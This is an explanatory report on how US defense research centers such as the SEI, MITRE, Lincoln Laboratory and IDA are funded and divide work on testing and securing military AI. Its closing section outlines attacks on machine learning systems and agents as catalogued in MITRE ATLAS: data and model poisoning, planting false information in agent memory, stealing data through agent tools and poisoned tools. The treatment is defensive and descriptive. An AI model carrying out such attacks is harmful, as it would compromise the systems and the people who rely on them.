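# The Software Engineering Institute, MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and other US defense research centers: who does what in AI testing and security

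## What are these research centers, and how does the Defense Department give them work?

The US Defense Department gets much of its technical advice from nonprofit research centers that it pays for but does not run. A university or a nonprofit company employs the staff and operates the center under a long-term contract, which the department can renew for decades. One of these centers is the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), founded in 1984 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It works on software, including the testing and security of military AI. Other centers also work on military AI, and most are larger: the MITRE Corporation's defense center, Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, and a systems engineering center that Stevens Institute of Technology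 leads.

Most of these centers have the legal status of a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, Gallo (2026) counted 41 FFRDCs across the government, ten of them under the Defense Department. The model goes back to the Second World War, when federal pay and hiring rules made it hard for the government to recruit scientists. Contractors were, and still are, exempt from those rules.

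### What the status allows and forbids

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, section 35.017 of the government's purchasing rules (the Federal Acquisition Regulation), defines an FFRDC as a center that meets a long-term research need that government staff and ordinary contractors can't meet as effectively. To do this work, it gets access to government and company data that ordinary contractors don't normally get, some of it sensitive or proprietary. In return, it must stay independent, be free of conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the government office responsible for it.

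It must also keep out of the market. A weapons maker has little reason to open its source code to a center that might bid against it next year. The older wording on this point was soft: it was "not the Government's intent" that a center use its privileged access to compete with companies. In the revised rule, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), centers "must not" do so. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) put the revised rule into force for defense contracts on 1 February 2026. (Department of War is a secondary name that the Defense Department has used since September 2025.)

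As an exception, the SEI, Lincoln Laboratory and a computing center that IDA runs for the National Security Agency may answer open calls for proposals in programs that promote research, development, demonstration or technology transfer. The exception does not cover MITRE's defense center or IDA's main center.

The Defense Department adds its own rules in *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), an instruction that binds every defense office. A center may not do commercial work or stand in for government employees. Its parent organization may not normally work for profit-making companies outside the center, but the instruction exempts universities. Carnegie Mellon's own departments can therefore do research for an AI company, while MITRE would need its sponsor to make an exception.

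A university-affiliated research center (UARC) is similar to an FFRDC, but it must belong to a university and have education as part of its mission, and it has more freedom to compete for contracts. No statute defines UARCs. The Department of Defense's *UARC Management Plan* covers designated university laboratories that receive, on average, more than $6 million a year without competition to maintain an essential capability. Gallo, drawing on Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes oversight of UARCs as lighter than that of FFRDCs, whose sponsors must approve all work before it goes on contract. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because a UARC's sponsor is also responsible for approving all its work, according to the department's official list of both types, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated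 Research Centers*.

The types and sponsors in the table come from that list, and the spending figures from Gallo.

| Center | Operator | Type, year founded | Sponsor | Federally funded R&D, fiscal 2024 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | FFRDC, 1984 | Research and engineering office | $147.4 million | Software engineering and software security |
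| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE Corporation | FFRDC, 1958 | Research and engineering office | $1,431.7 million | Engineering complex systems so that they meet operational needs |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | FFRDC, 1951 | Research and engineering office | $1,360.6 million | Developing and prototyping new technology |
| Systems and Analyses Center | Institute for Defense Analyses | FFRDC, 1956 | Acquisition and sustainment office | $234.6 million | Independent analysis for policy and strategy |
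| Applied Physics Laboratory | Johns Hopkins University | UARC, 1942 | Navy | No comparable figure | Keeping up essential engineering and research skills |
| Systems Engineering Research Center | Stevens Institute of Technology | UARC, 2008 | Research and engineering office | No comparable figure | Research on systems engineering |

"Research and engineering office" means the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. For MITRE, Lincoln, IDA and the Applied Physics Laboratory, the last column gives the department's general purpose for centers of that kind, which is broad enough to include much AI work. Gallo gives only a range for the UARCs. In fiscal 2023, federal agencies committed between $355,000 and $963 million to each center.

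The SEI spends about a tenth as much as Lincoln Laboratory or MITRE's defense center. MITRE runs six FFRDCs for different parts of the government, so a MITRE publication on AI is not necessarily Defense Department work. The six centers do about $2.4 billion of federally funded research in total, and the defense center accounts for roughly 60 percent of that.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose an Army office is buying an AI model that picks out vehicles in drone footage and wants to know how often the model fails in bad weather. The steps in this example follow the Department of Defense instruction.

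The Army office starts by writing a project description that covers the objective, method, schedule, cost and staff time. It also has to justify using an FFRDC. It may talk to several centers before it picks one, so the SEI and Lincoln could both hear about the same problem. Anything a center drafts during those talks can't be shared unless that center agrees in writing.

The description then goes to the chosen center's sponsor, which for the SEI is the research and engineering office. The sponsor checks that the task fits the sponsoring agreement, which sets the center's purpose and skills for up to five years at a time. It also checks that the center has enough of its yearly staff allowance left. No task goes on contract until the sponsor approves it, and the sponsor can delay less urgent tasks.

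The Army office then sends the money using a standard form, the Military Interdepartmental Purchase Request, and a contracting officer adds the task to the center's existing contract without a new competition. A civilian agency can use the same contract with different paperwork if its task does not interfere with defense work. It also pays a charge for the service, as the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Assisted Acquisition Cost Recovery Charge for Non-Department of Defense (DoD) Customers* (2023) explains for the SEI and Lincoln contracts.

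While the center works on a project, the Army office assigns someone to follow it, help with access to data, and report to the sponsor on how well the center is doing. At the end, the results go to the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's collection of technical reports, except for Top Secret documents and some communications and intelligence material. Sending a report there does not publish it. Each sponsoring agreement provides for a review before publication, and the department releases research results only "as appropriate", so outsiders may well read about a test method without learning which weapon the center tried it on.

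The Army office paid for this task, and other offices pay for theirs in the same way. A center may also have core funding, a budget line of its own that does not depend on any one customer. The instruction allows centers to do some independent research, which the sponsor knows about but does not direct in detail. (The department's phrase "core work" means something different: any task that fits the center's agreed purpose, whoever pays.)

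Each year, Congress caps the number of staff years that defense money can buy from the ten FFRDCs together. One staff year equals 1,810 paid hours. The Department of Defense list gives a ceiling of 6,053 staff years, about 11 million hours, with 1,148 staff years reserved for centers that do studies and analysis, such as IDA's. Work for civilian agencies does not count toward the cap, and intelligence programs have separate limits. Sponsors ask for far more than the cap allows, and defense officials told GAO in 2018 that it pushed work into later years. In 2016, the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the department, found it unclear how rigorously the department allocates the staff years.

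### The SEI's 2025 contract

In June 2025 the department renewed its contract with Carnegie Mellon to operate the SEI. The contract is worth up to $1,500,941,451 and ends on 30 June 2030, according to the award notice reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts made the award without competition. HigherGov (2025), a database of government contracts, lists the legal basis as an exception for maintaining an essential research capability. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, Theresa Mayer, the university's vice president for research, linked the SEI's work to "critical trustworthy AI". Jason Brown succeeded Paul Nielsen as the SEI's director in 2026.

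Hanscom also handles the contracts for Lincoln and MITRE. Collins, in *Strategic Services' branch receives contracting unit award for 2025*, describes a single branch there that renewed the SEI and Lincoln agreements and reworked MITRE's. So three of the centers in the table share a sponsor and a contracting office. The Air Force administers the contracts, while the sponsor decides what work belongs at each center.

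The published figures for the renewal appear to conflict. Collins describes two ten-year contracts worth about $30 billion in total, and HigherGov lists the SEI award at $3.2 billion. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence* reported five years and $1.5 billion, which matches the award notice. A five-year term with an option for five more would explain the difference, but this is a guess.

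This is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which sets a ceiling on what the government may order. The money comes later, task by task, so none of these sums is a budget. On the day of the award, the Air Force committed $416,000, or about 0.03 percent of the ceiling.

Spread evenly over five years, the ceiling comes to $300 million a year, about twice the $147.4 million in federally funded research spending that the SEI had in fiscal 2024. The previous contract, which covered that spending, allowed up to $2.7 billion over five years, an average of $540 million a year, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*. The ceiling fell by almost half in 2025, but this doesn't mean the SEI's income did, because its spending had been far below the ceiling. The cap on staff years is more likely to limit the SEI's work in practice.

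The SEI's own line in the defense budget was about $15 million in fiscal 2018, which is 5 percent of the new contract's average yearly ceiling and about a tenth of what the SEI spent in 2024. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the research and engineering office can also buy tasks with other money, but it suggests that most of the SEI's work begins with an office that has a problem and funds to spend on it. The sponsor decides whether a task is suitable and how urgent it is, but probably does not propose most of them. The SEI's AI work is therefore likely to depend mainly on what its customers want to buy, and only in small part on its own research plan.

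### Where the CDAO now sits

One likely customer for AI work is the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of data and AI across the department and also has a testing mission. On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered it to report to the research and engineering office, effective immediately, according to the CDAO's *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025). A wider reorganization in January 2026 kept it there. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* lists the CDAO under Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, together with the research agency DARPA and the Test Resource Management Center. Breaking Defense reported that DARPA and the test center answered to Michael before the change.

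The sponsors have not changed. The CDAO does not sponsor any of the centers in the table, the acquisition and sustainment office still sponsors IDA, and the Navy still sponsors the Applied Physics Laboratory. But Michael now oversees both the CDAO and the office that sponsors the SEI, Lincoln, MITRE's defense center and the Stevens-led center. That could make it easier to decide which center should take an AI task, since disputes could be settled within his organization. It also makes it somewhat harder for the centers to give independent advice. If the CDAO asks the SEI to judge an AI system that the CDAO wants to field, the CDAO and the SEI's sponsor have the same boss.

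### Reviews, and the complaint about competition

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a 90-day assessment of the whole defense research enterprise, which includes the department's own laboratories as well as FFRDCs and UARCs. In March a Reagan Institute report called for a similar audit. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to the report, told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) that the aim was to find work that duplicates or competes with what companies already do.

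The department's assessment found that the evidence did not support consolidating or eliminating centers, and its 14 recommendations concern buildings, staffing and efficiency, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* (2026). The review team gathered more than 200 data submissions and visited 30 sites, including about a third of the UARCs and three of the ten FFRDCs. Defense News' *The Pentagon's research infrastructure is deteriorating, study finds* (2026) called the picture mixed because the report describes the system as "fundamentally sound" but its facilities as decaying. The heaviest staff losses in the report, about 14 percent, were at the government's own laboratories, not at the contractor-run centers. An outside panel contributed, but the team that wrote the report works in the research and engineering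 office, which sponsors several of the centers under review.

The complaint that these centers escape competition is much older. Gallo cites a 1997 report in which the Defense Science Board, another advisory panel, found no justification for the lack of competition in much of the centers' work. The Professional Services Council, a trade association whose members want this work, argues that companies now do systems engineering as well as FFRDCs do, or better, an argument aimed at centers like MITRE's. The Council acknowledges that FFRDCs have laboratories and test facilities that other contractors lack, which helps Lincoln's case more than that of a center that mainly gives advice. In 2016, the Defense Business Board said that companies could supply most of the technical services, but that conflicts of interest, access to confidential data and long experience often remained good reasons to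 use a center.

Competition also has drawbacks. The Energy Department, which does put its laboratory contracts out to bid, estimated in 2009 that one contest took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. In most cases the new operators performed no better than the old ones.

GAO found in 2008 that the Defense Department still awarded these contracts without competition but had begun to review each center more thoroughly before renewal. The department's instruction now requires the review to list the alternatives, including companies and other FFRDCs, and give a reason for rejecting each one. The sponsor conducts the review, and the under secretary for research and engineering approves it. For the SEI, Lincoln and MITRE's defense center, the same office does both.

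That office may also lack information it needs. GAO reported in 2022 that the office had no yearly access to information on how well the department's FFRDCs perform, and that such information could help it spot duplicated work. GAO asked the department to require sponsors to provide it. In May 2026, Gallo still listed this as a change Congress could require.

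## Who does what in testing military AI?

Three Defense Department offices shape the testing of military AI, and the research centers have worked for all of them. The developmental test office, part of the research and engineering office, deals with systems still in development. The operational test office judges weapons under realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983, and no weapon can go into full production without its approval, according to CBS News. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supplies shared test tools.

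The centers divide the work roughly by method. The SEI studies how far operators should trust an AI system, MITRE scores how a team builds one, Lincoln Laboratory makes test software, and IDA helps with the Defense Department's written guidance. The work of the SEI, MITRE and IDA overlaps a good deal.

### The SEI's trust center

In 2023 the SEI and the research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, or CaTE. Law, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) define calibrated trust as trust that matches a system's trustworthiness. Trust is the user's belief that the system will be helpful and safe in a given situation, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. For example, the Army's vehicle-spotting model might be right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent in fog. Operators would trust it too much if they accepted every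 answer in fog, and too little if they rechecked every answer on a clear day.

The center started with about $20 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. Kimberly Sablon, who led work on trusted AI in the research and engineering office, described it as a consortium that would bring testers and researchers together and give companies common standards of evidence. She planned to use observations from tabletop exercises to design simulations. The sponsor's slides, the Department of Defense's *Cognitive Autonomy*, list four strands of work: measures of trust, experiments with military users, ethics and security in design, and training for testers.

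The consortium's membership is unclear. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* mentions all the military branches and unnamed "partners in industry and academia". Sablon told DefenseScoop that her office was working closely with the CDAO. Neither account names MITRE, Lincoln or IDA.

On 11 April 2025 Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice published the center's guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person. It covers weapons that contain machine learning models, from development through testing to validation, which checks that a system meets its users' needs. A summary, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), describes the guidebook's emphasis as "system trustworthiness and operator trust". Developers and testers therefore need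 to measure whether operators know when to doubt the weapon, as well as how often it picks the right target.

Five months later, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) described the department's models and measures of teamwork between people and autonomous systems as not yet "comprehensive or mature". Those measures were CaTE's main subject. Its two years of work had evidently not produced a standard the department considered settled, although $20 million is a small sum for the task.

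Sablon had funding for fiscal 2024 and hoped for more in 2025. The guidebook's date suggests that the work continued into fiscal 2025. No public document appears to show whether the department still funds the center.

### MITRE's checklists

MITRE's work starts earlier, with how a team builds the system. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the developmental test office, proposes a score that testers calculate before they write their test strategy. It cites *Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (SEPTAR), a 2023 MITRE document by Pomales and six others.

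The test lead fills in a set of checklists with the program manager and technical specialists. One checklist has 14 items on the detailed requirements for the AI, such as whether they specify when the model needs retraining and whether end users helped write them.

Each answer changes the test plan, and gaps in the development work lead to more testing. If the program has defined the limits of its hardware, testers test up to those limits; otherwise, they test until the hardware fails. If the program has a written procedure for swapping in a retrained model, an AI specialist reviews it; otherwise, the testers ask for a live demonstration.

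The method is easy to repeat and should help testers who are new to AI. But in September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to pilot it, so there is no public evidence yet that systems with high scores perform better in the field.

MITRE also has a broader AI assurance process and a laboratory for that work. Calibrated trust was one of the themes of its 2018 guide on teamwork between people and machines, which predates CaTE.

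### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

IDA also works for the developmental test office. In February 2025, the office issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) under its own name. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) presented the guidebook for IDA in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*. IDA also collects comments and recruits contributors for a second edition, and it probably had a large part in writing the first.

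According to the guidebook, testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively. A model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a small change in its input can change its output, so a good result under one set of conditions is weak evidence of how the model will perform under others. The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early and add formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that certain failures can't happen. The evaluation then describes the system's abilities, limits and risks, including under untested conditions.

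The guidebook's first edition leaves most testing of generative AI to later editions. It also sets aside systems that follow rules written by people, which it treats as ordinary software. MITRE (2024) deliberately included such systems in its list of questions for building trustworthy AI. A rule-based mission planner would therefore count as AI for MITRE's questions but not for most of the guidebook.

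The three centers also mean different things by trustworthiness:

| | SEI | MITRE | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system trustworthy | Safety and reliability, with the operator's trust as a separate matter | It keeps its information confidential, intact and available | It does its job, avoids undesirable behavior, and its users employ it correctly |
| Main evidence | Exercises, simulations and experiments with military users | Checklists on how the team built the system | Tests, mathematical proofs and insight into the model's workings |
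| When | Throughout development and testing | Before the test strategy | From early development onward |
| What the tester gets | Methods for measuring trust and gathering evidence | Recommendations for the test plan | A description of abilities, limits and risks |

Pomales and Charnetzki took their definition from a glossary by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and wrote that the department now follows it. The definition comes from information security, so a model that mistakes ambulances for tanks could still meet it as long as its data stayed safe. It fits their method poorly, because their checklists cover much more, including bias, monitoring and explanations.

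A reliable model that operators routinely misuse fails IDA's definition, because correct use is one of the three conditions. Under the SEI's approach, the system may be trustworthy even though the operators' trust in it is badly calibrated. MITRE's definition does not cover such misuse. A program manager who asked all three centers whether the system was trustworthy could get three different answers, each correct under that center's definition.

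The research and engineering office is responsible for all this work and could settle the terms. It commissioned an earlier paper on the same subject from IDA, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021).

### Lincoln Laboratory and the shared test tools

Lincoln Laboratory's work deals more directly with the models themselves. In 2021 its researchers set out principles for evaluating a model's performance and its robustness, meaning how well it performs when its input changes. Since then the CDAO has assembled a set of software libraries for such tests, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). The list of developers in this table comes from CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*.

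| Developer | Tools | Use |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | JATIC toolbox, rAI Toolbox | Common interface; altering data to test robustness |
| IBM | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Attacks on models and defenses against them |
| TwoSix Tech | Armory | Running attack tests on a large scale |
| Kitware | XAI Toolkit, Natural Robustness Toolkit | Showing which parts of an image influenced an answer; simulating realistic changes to images |
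| ARiA | Dataset analysis library | Comparing data sets and detecting drift |
| MORSE Corp | Terminus, RealLabel, Gradient | Splitting data fairly; finding wrong labels; producing reports |
| Quansight | Nebari | A platform for data science work |

The common interface gives the other tools shared formats for models, data and measures. A tester can alter images with one company's tool and report the model's performance with another's, without rewriting the code that connects them. "MIT" most likely means Lincoln Laboratory, which does much of the university's defense work, but the CDAO did not name the laboratory. The list does not include the SEI, MITRE or IDA, though staff at any FFRDC or UARC can ask for access to the tools.

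JATIC covers only the model itself, starting with models that classify images or find objects in them. The CDAO treats model testing as one of four kinds of test. The other three cover the model within a larger system, the system with its users, and the system and its users in realistic missions. The SEI's research on trust mainly concerns testing with users. Lincoln could measure how often the Army's model fails in fog, and the SEI could measure whether operators notice the failures, but no joint AI project between the two centers appears to be public.

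Lincoln also runs an annual workshop where such projects might begin. The seventh took place in November 2025 and included a day on trustworthy AI, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2025). Earlier workshops drew more than 500 people from universities, companies and government. The workshop is open only to US citizens, except for some sessions that also admit permanent residents.

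### The university-led centers

Virginia Tech, working through the center that Stevens Institute of Technology leads, built a prototype "test harness" for the operational test office. A test harness is software that brings data, models and tests together. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes trials of the prototype on two kinds of AI.

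The first kind classifies radio signals. The team generated artificial signals and measured what percentage of the possible pairs of conditions appeared in each data set. A set with a restricted range of frequencies contained 17.5 percent of the pairs, and one with the full range contained them all. Pairs matter because a model trained on two conditions separately can still fail when they occur together. If the Army trained its model only on foggy days and clear nights, the training data would include fog and darkness but no foggy nights.

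The second kind was large language models, the technology behind chatbots. For these, the team surveyed existing methods and sorted the tasks and qualities to test, but did not separate the language model from the system around it. Freeman and colleagues concluded that a harness for ordinary classifiers is fairly straightforward to build, but that one for generative AI needs more research, including on how to weigh results when a model's tasks have competing goals.

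The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), another UARC, held a workshop on operational testing in January 2021. ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024) reduced the user's side of testing to whether an AI tool is useful, whether it is usable, and whether people rely on it appropriately. The last question is very close to the one CaTE took up two years after the workshop.

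### A study with SEI and Lincoln members

Staff of the SEI and Lincoln worked together on a National Academies study of AI testing in the Air Force, but they served as individual experts on a committee, which is a much looser connection than a shared project. Thomas Longstaff, the SEI's chief technology officer, co-chaired the committee with May Casterline of the chip company NVIDIA, and Robert Bond of Lincoln was a member, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems under Operational Conditions*. Longstaff had earlier led cybersecurity projects at the Applied Physics Laboratory.

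*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for buying, testing and maintaining AI. It traced the problem to the way the Air Force tests aircraft. A new aircraft passes developmental tests, then operational tests, and then enters service. But an AI model is certain to meet conditions in service that its training data did not include. Engineers then have to retrain it and test it again on both old and new conditions, which they can do only if the aircraft has recorded its sensor data.

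Commercial tools for this cycle often rely on a fast, constant connection to a data center, which a unit near the front may not have. The committee knew of no product on the market that met the Air Force's needs, and advised it to work with companies to adapt existing ones. NVIDIA, Casterline's employer, supplied the chapter's diagrams and sells products in this market, so that advice deserves some caution. The finding about the missing process is better supported, because it came from presentations by the Air Force's own test leaders.

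### Is the testing too fragmented?

In a survey by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), military programs said they were paying for their own test resources but wanted shared ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for making regular, standardized tests a fixed part of military AI programs instead of running separate pilots.

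There is also a good argument for having several testers. A center that helped design a system should not be its only judge, and a second team may find a fault that the first one missed. But this works only if the two teams test the same system separately and compare their results. There is no known public example of two centers doing this with a military AI system, though it may have happened in restricted work. The centers' public work consists mostly of writing methods and building tools, and overlap there brings little of the benefit of a second opinion.

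Different definitions make it harder for one team to check another's results, because the two may be measuring different things. The teams' tools are converging faster than their definitions. The February 2025 guidebook has a section on the CDAO's test frameworks, and Pomales and Charnetzki hope that CDAO tools will eventually automate parts of their checklists.

### The 2025 cuts to operational testing

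In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to stop any work that was redundant or not required by law. His order cut its staff from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended its contractor support. The office had spent much of its money on IDA, MITRE, the defense contractor CACI and universities including MIT, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told DefenseScoop that the change removed redundancy and returned the office to the oversight role Congress intended.

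Hegseth expected to save about $300 million a year, but Pentagon comptroller figures show a slower decline. The operational testing account fell from $348.7 million in fiscal 2025 to $336.1 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $112.4 million, two-thirds less than in 2026.

IDA was especially exposed because it had long provided the office with analysis. It also manages the office's test data repository. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) asked Congress to consider whether the department needs its own repository, and reported that, for several reasons, the office had reduced the number of programs it oversees. Scanlon (2026) wrote in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the staff cuts meant weapons reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

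The effect on AI testing is less clear. The operational test office sponsored Virginia Tech's harness, and no public document shows whether that work continued. According to the Department of Defense's *Carnegie Mellon University Software Engineering Institute*, the SEI was also helping the office find software vulnerabilities with tools that imitate known cyber threats. It is also unclear whether that work continued. CaTE had a different sponsor, so the order did not affect it directly.

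Developmental testers kept publishing after the order. MITRE's briefing and the guidebook on autonomous systems both came out four months later, in September 2025. More of the visible work on AI testing now comes from the research and engineering office, which also promotes the technology, and less from the office that Congress set up to be independent of the weapons' developers. The Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

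Outsiders can also see less of the test results. By August 2026 the operational test office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth demanding an explanation.

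## Who does what in protecting AI systems from attack?

A model that does well in tests can still fail when someone tries to fool it or tampers with its training data. Cooperation between the centers is more clearly documented in security than in testing. The SEI receives reports of specific flaws and works with companies to fix them, while MITRE catalogues the methods attackers use. The SEI and the Applied Physics Laboratory have also evaluated software that looks for hidden backdoors in models.

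### The 2020 threat matrix

In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organizations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a chart of ways to attack machine learning (ML) systems. In a Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 businesses lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. The matrix has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, because many security analysts already knew how to read it.

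MITRE named the SEI as one of 11 collaborators on the matrix, including IBM, NVIDIA and Airbus. The SEI's part was probably small. Microsoft said that it and MITRE created the matrix and checked that the attacks worked against real products, while researchers at the SEI and two universities gave input. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* suggested a larger role by listing the SEI with Microsoft and MITRE, ahead of the other ten collaborators, but Microsoft was in a better position to know who did what.

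The SEI did have relevant experience, since its CERT Coordination Center had issued its first public warning about machine learning earlier in 2020, explaining that attackers could make many current systems misclassify whatever they chose. That year, four SEI staff members also asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt et al., 2020) what would happen if flaws in machine learning got identifiers, as flaws in ordinary software do. The matrix describes methods that work against many systems, whereas an identifier refers to a particular flaw, so that anyone using the affected product can find out whether it needs repair. MITRE's work on AI security still differs from the SEI's in roughly this way.

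MITRE later renamed the matrix ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, and opened a public website for it in June 2021. In *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, Eidson counted 16 organizations working on ATLAS with MITRE and Microsoft.

### How ATLAS works

ATLAS breaks an attack into steps. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given step, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Suppose an attacker wants the Army's vehicle-spotting model to overlook certain trucks. The attacker doctors a set of vehicle photographs and posts it online, hoping that the Army's contractor will train the model on it. Posting the photographs is a technique that serves the tactic of resource development, which means gathering what the attack will need. ATLAS also lists defenses, which it calls mitigations. Here, the contractor could clean the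 training data and test the finished model for hidden triggers.

Case studies describe real attacks and realistic demonstrations. MITRE (2023) cited one case in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system caused losses of over $77 million.

The catalogue has grown much faster since 2025 than before. The table's first row comes from MITRE (2021), the second from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the third from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a guide by a company that trains security staff.

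| Date | Tactics | Techniques, including variants | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 47 | None listed | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170 | 35 | 57 |

The data file behind the website, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), also has 16 tactics. MITRE numbers the main techniques from 0 to 115, so the figure of 170 must include the variants it calls sub-techniques.

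Much of the growth concerns AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or running programs. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and variants, most of them about agents, including ways to plant false information in an agent's memory and to steal data through the tools it uses. MITRE developed them with Zenity, a security company. In October, MITRE added a tactic called lateral movement, in which an attacker who has broken into one system uses it to reach others. Agents are useful to such an attacker because they often have wider permissions than an ordinary user account.

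MITRE has also sped up its work, and now updates ATLAS monthly and investigates some incidents as they happen (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). In February 2026, Sundar (2026) announced one such investigation in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. It dealt with OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without constant supervision. The team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for the techniques the attackers depended on, since blocking those would disrupt the most attacks. In July, ATLAS gained an entry on poisoned tools for agents, which mentions OpenClaw's tool registry as a place where attackers may distribute them.

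Since September 2025 MITRE has rated the evidence for each technique on a scale with three levels:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that it works.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

By July 2026, MITRE had rated publishing a poisoned dataset as Demonstrated and publishing a poisoned model as Realized. A defender with little money might therefore check downloaded models first. But the ratings are based on evidence, so a common technique can have a low rating because nobody has documented it. For example, MITRE rates reading a company's technical blog to plan an attack as only Feasible, although attackers can easily do this without leaving a trace.

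Most of this recent work came through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which private companies fund. Its partners on ATLAS include Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. The SEI is not on the partner lists MITRE published in 2024 and 2026, so its documented part in ATLAS is limited to the 2020 matrix.

### How the SEI handles a flaw

The SEI set up the CERT Coordination Center in 1988 as the world's first computer security incident response team. When someone finds a flaw, the center helps them and the companies that must fix it agree on what to do before the flaw becomes public. This process is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

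The SEI extended this work to AI with its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). The team started partial operations in August 2023 and full operations that October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). It concentrates on AI that defense and national security organizations use, but it also covers commercial products. Anyone can send it a report, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*.

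A typical case goes through these steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw on the CERT Coordination Center's website or through FLARE-AI, a newer reporting service.
2. Staff of the coordination center and AISIRT review the report and decide whether it needs action.
3. They contact the developer and any other companies whose products may have the same flaw, and arrange a repair and a date for publication.
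4. They can give the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public list of known flaws.
5. They can publish a vulnerability note that tells users what is wrong and what to do.

The third step is particularly important for AI, because many products may use the same model. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who find an AI flaw often report it to one company and don't check whether it affects others. She and a colleague at the SEI advised the team that built FLARE-AI, a service that turns a web form into a standard report. The user can send the report to the SEI, government agencies, model developers or incident databases.

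MITRE runs the CVE list for the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the SEI adds to that list when it assigns a CVE number. This practical link between the two centers comes from their roles in a wider system, not from a joint AI project.

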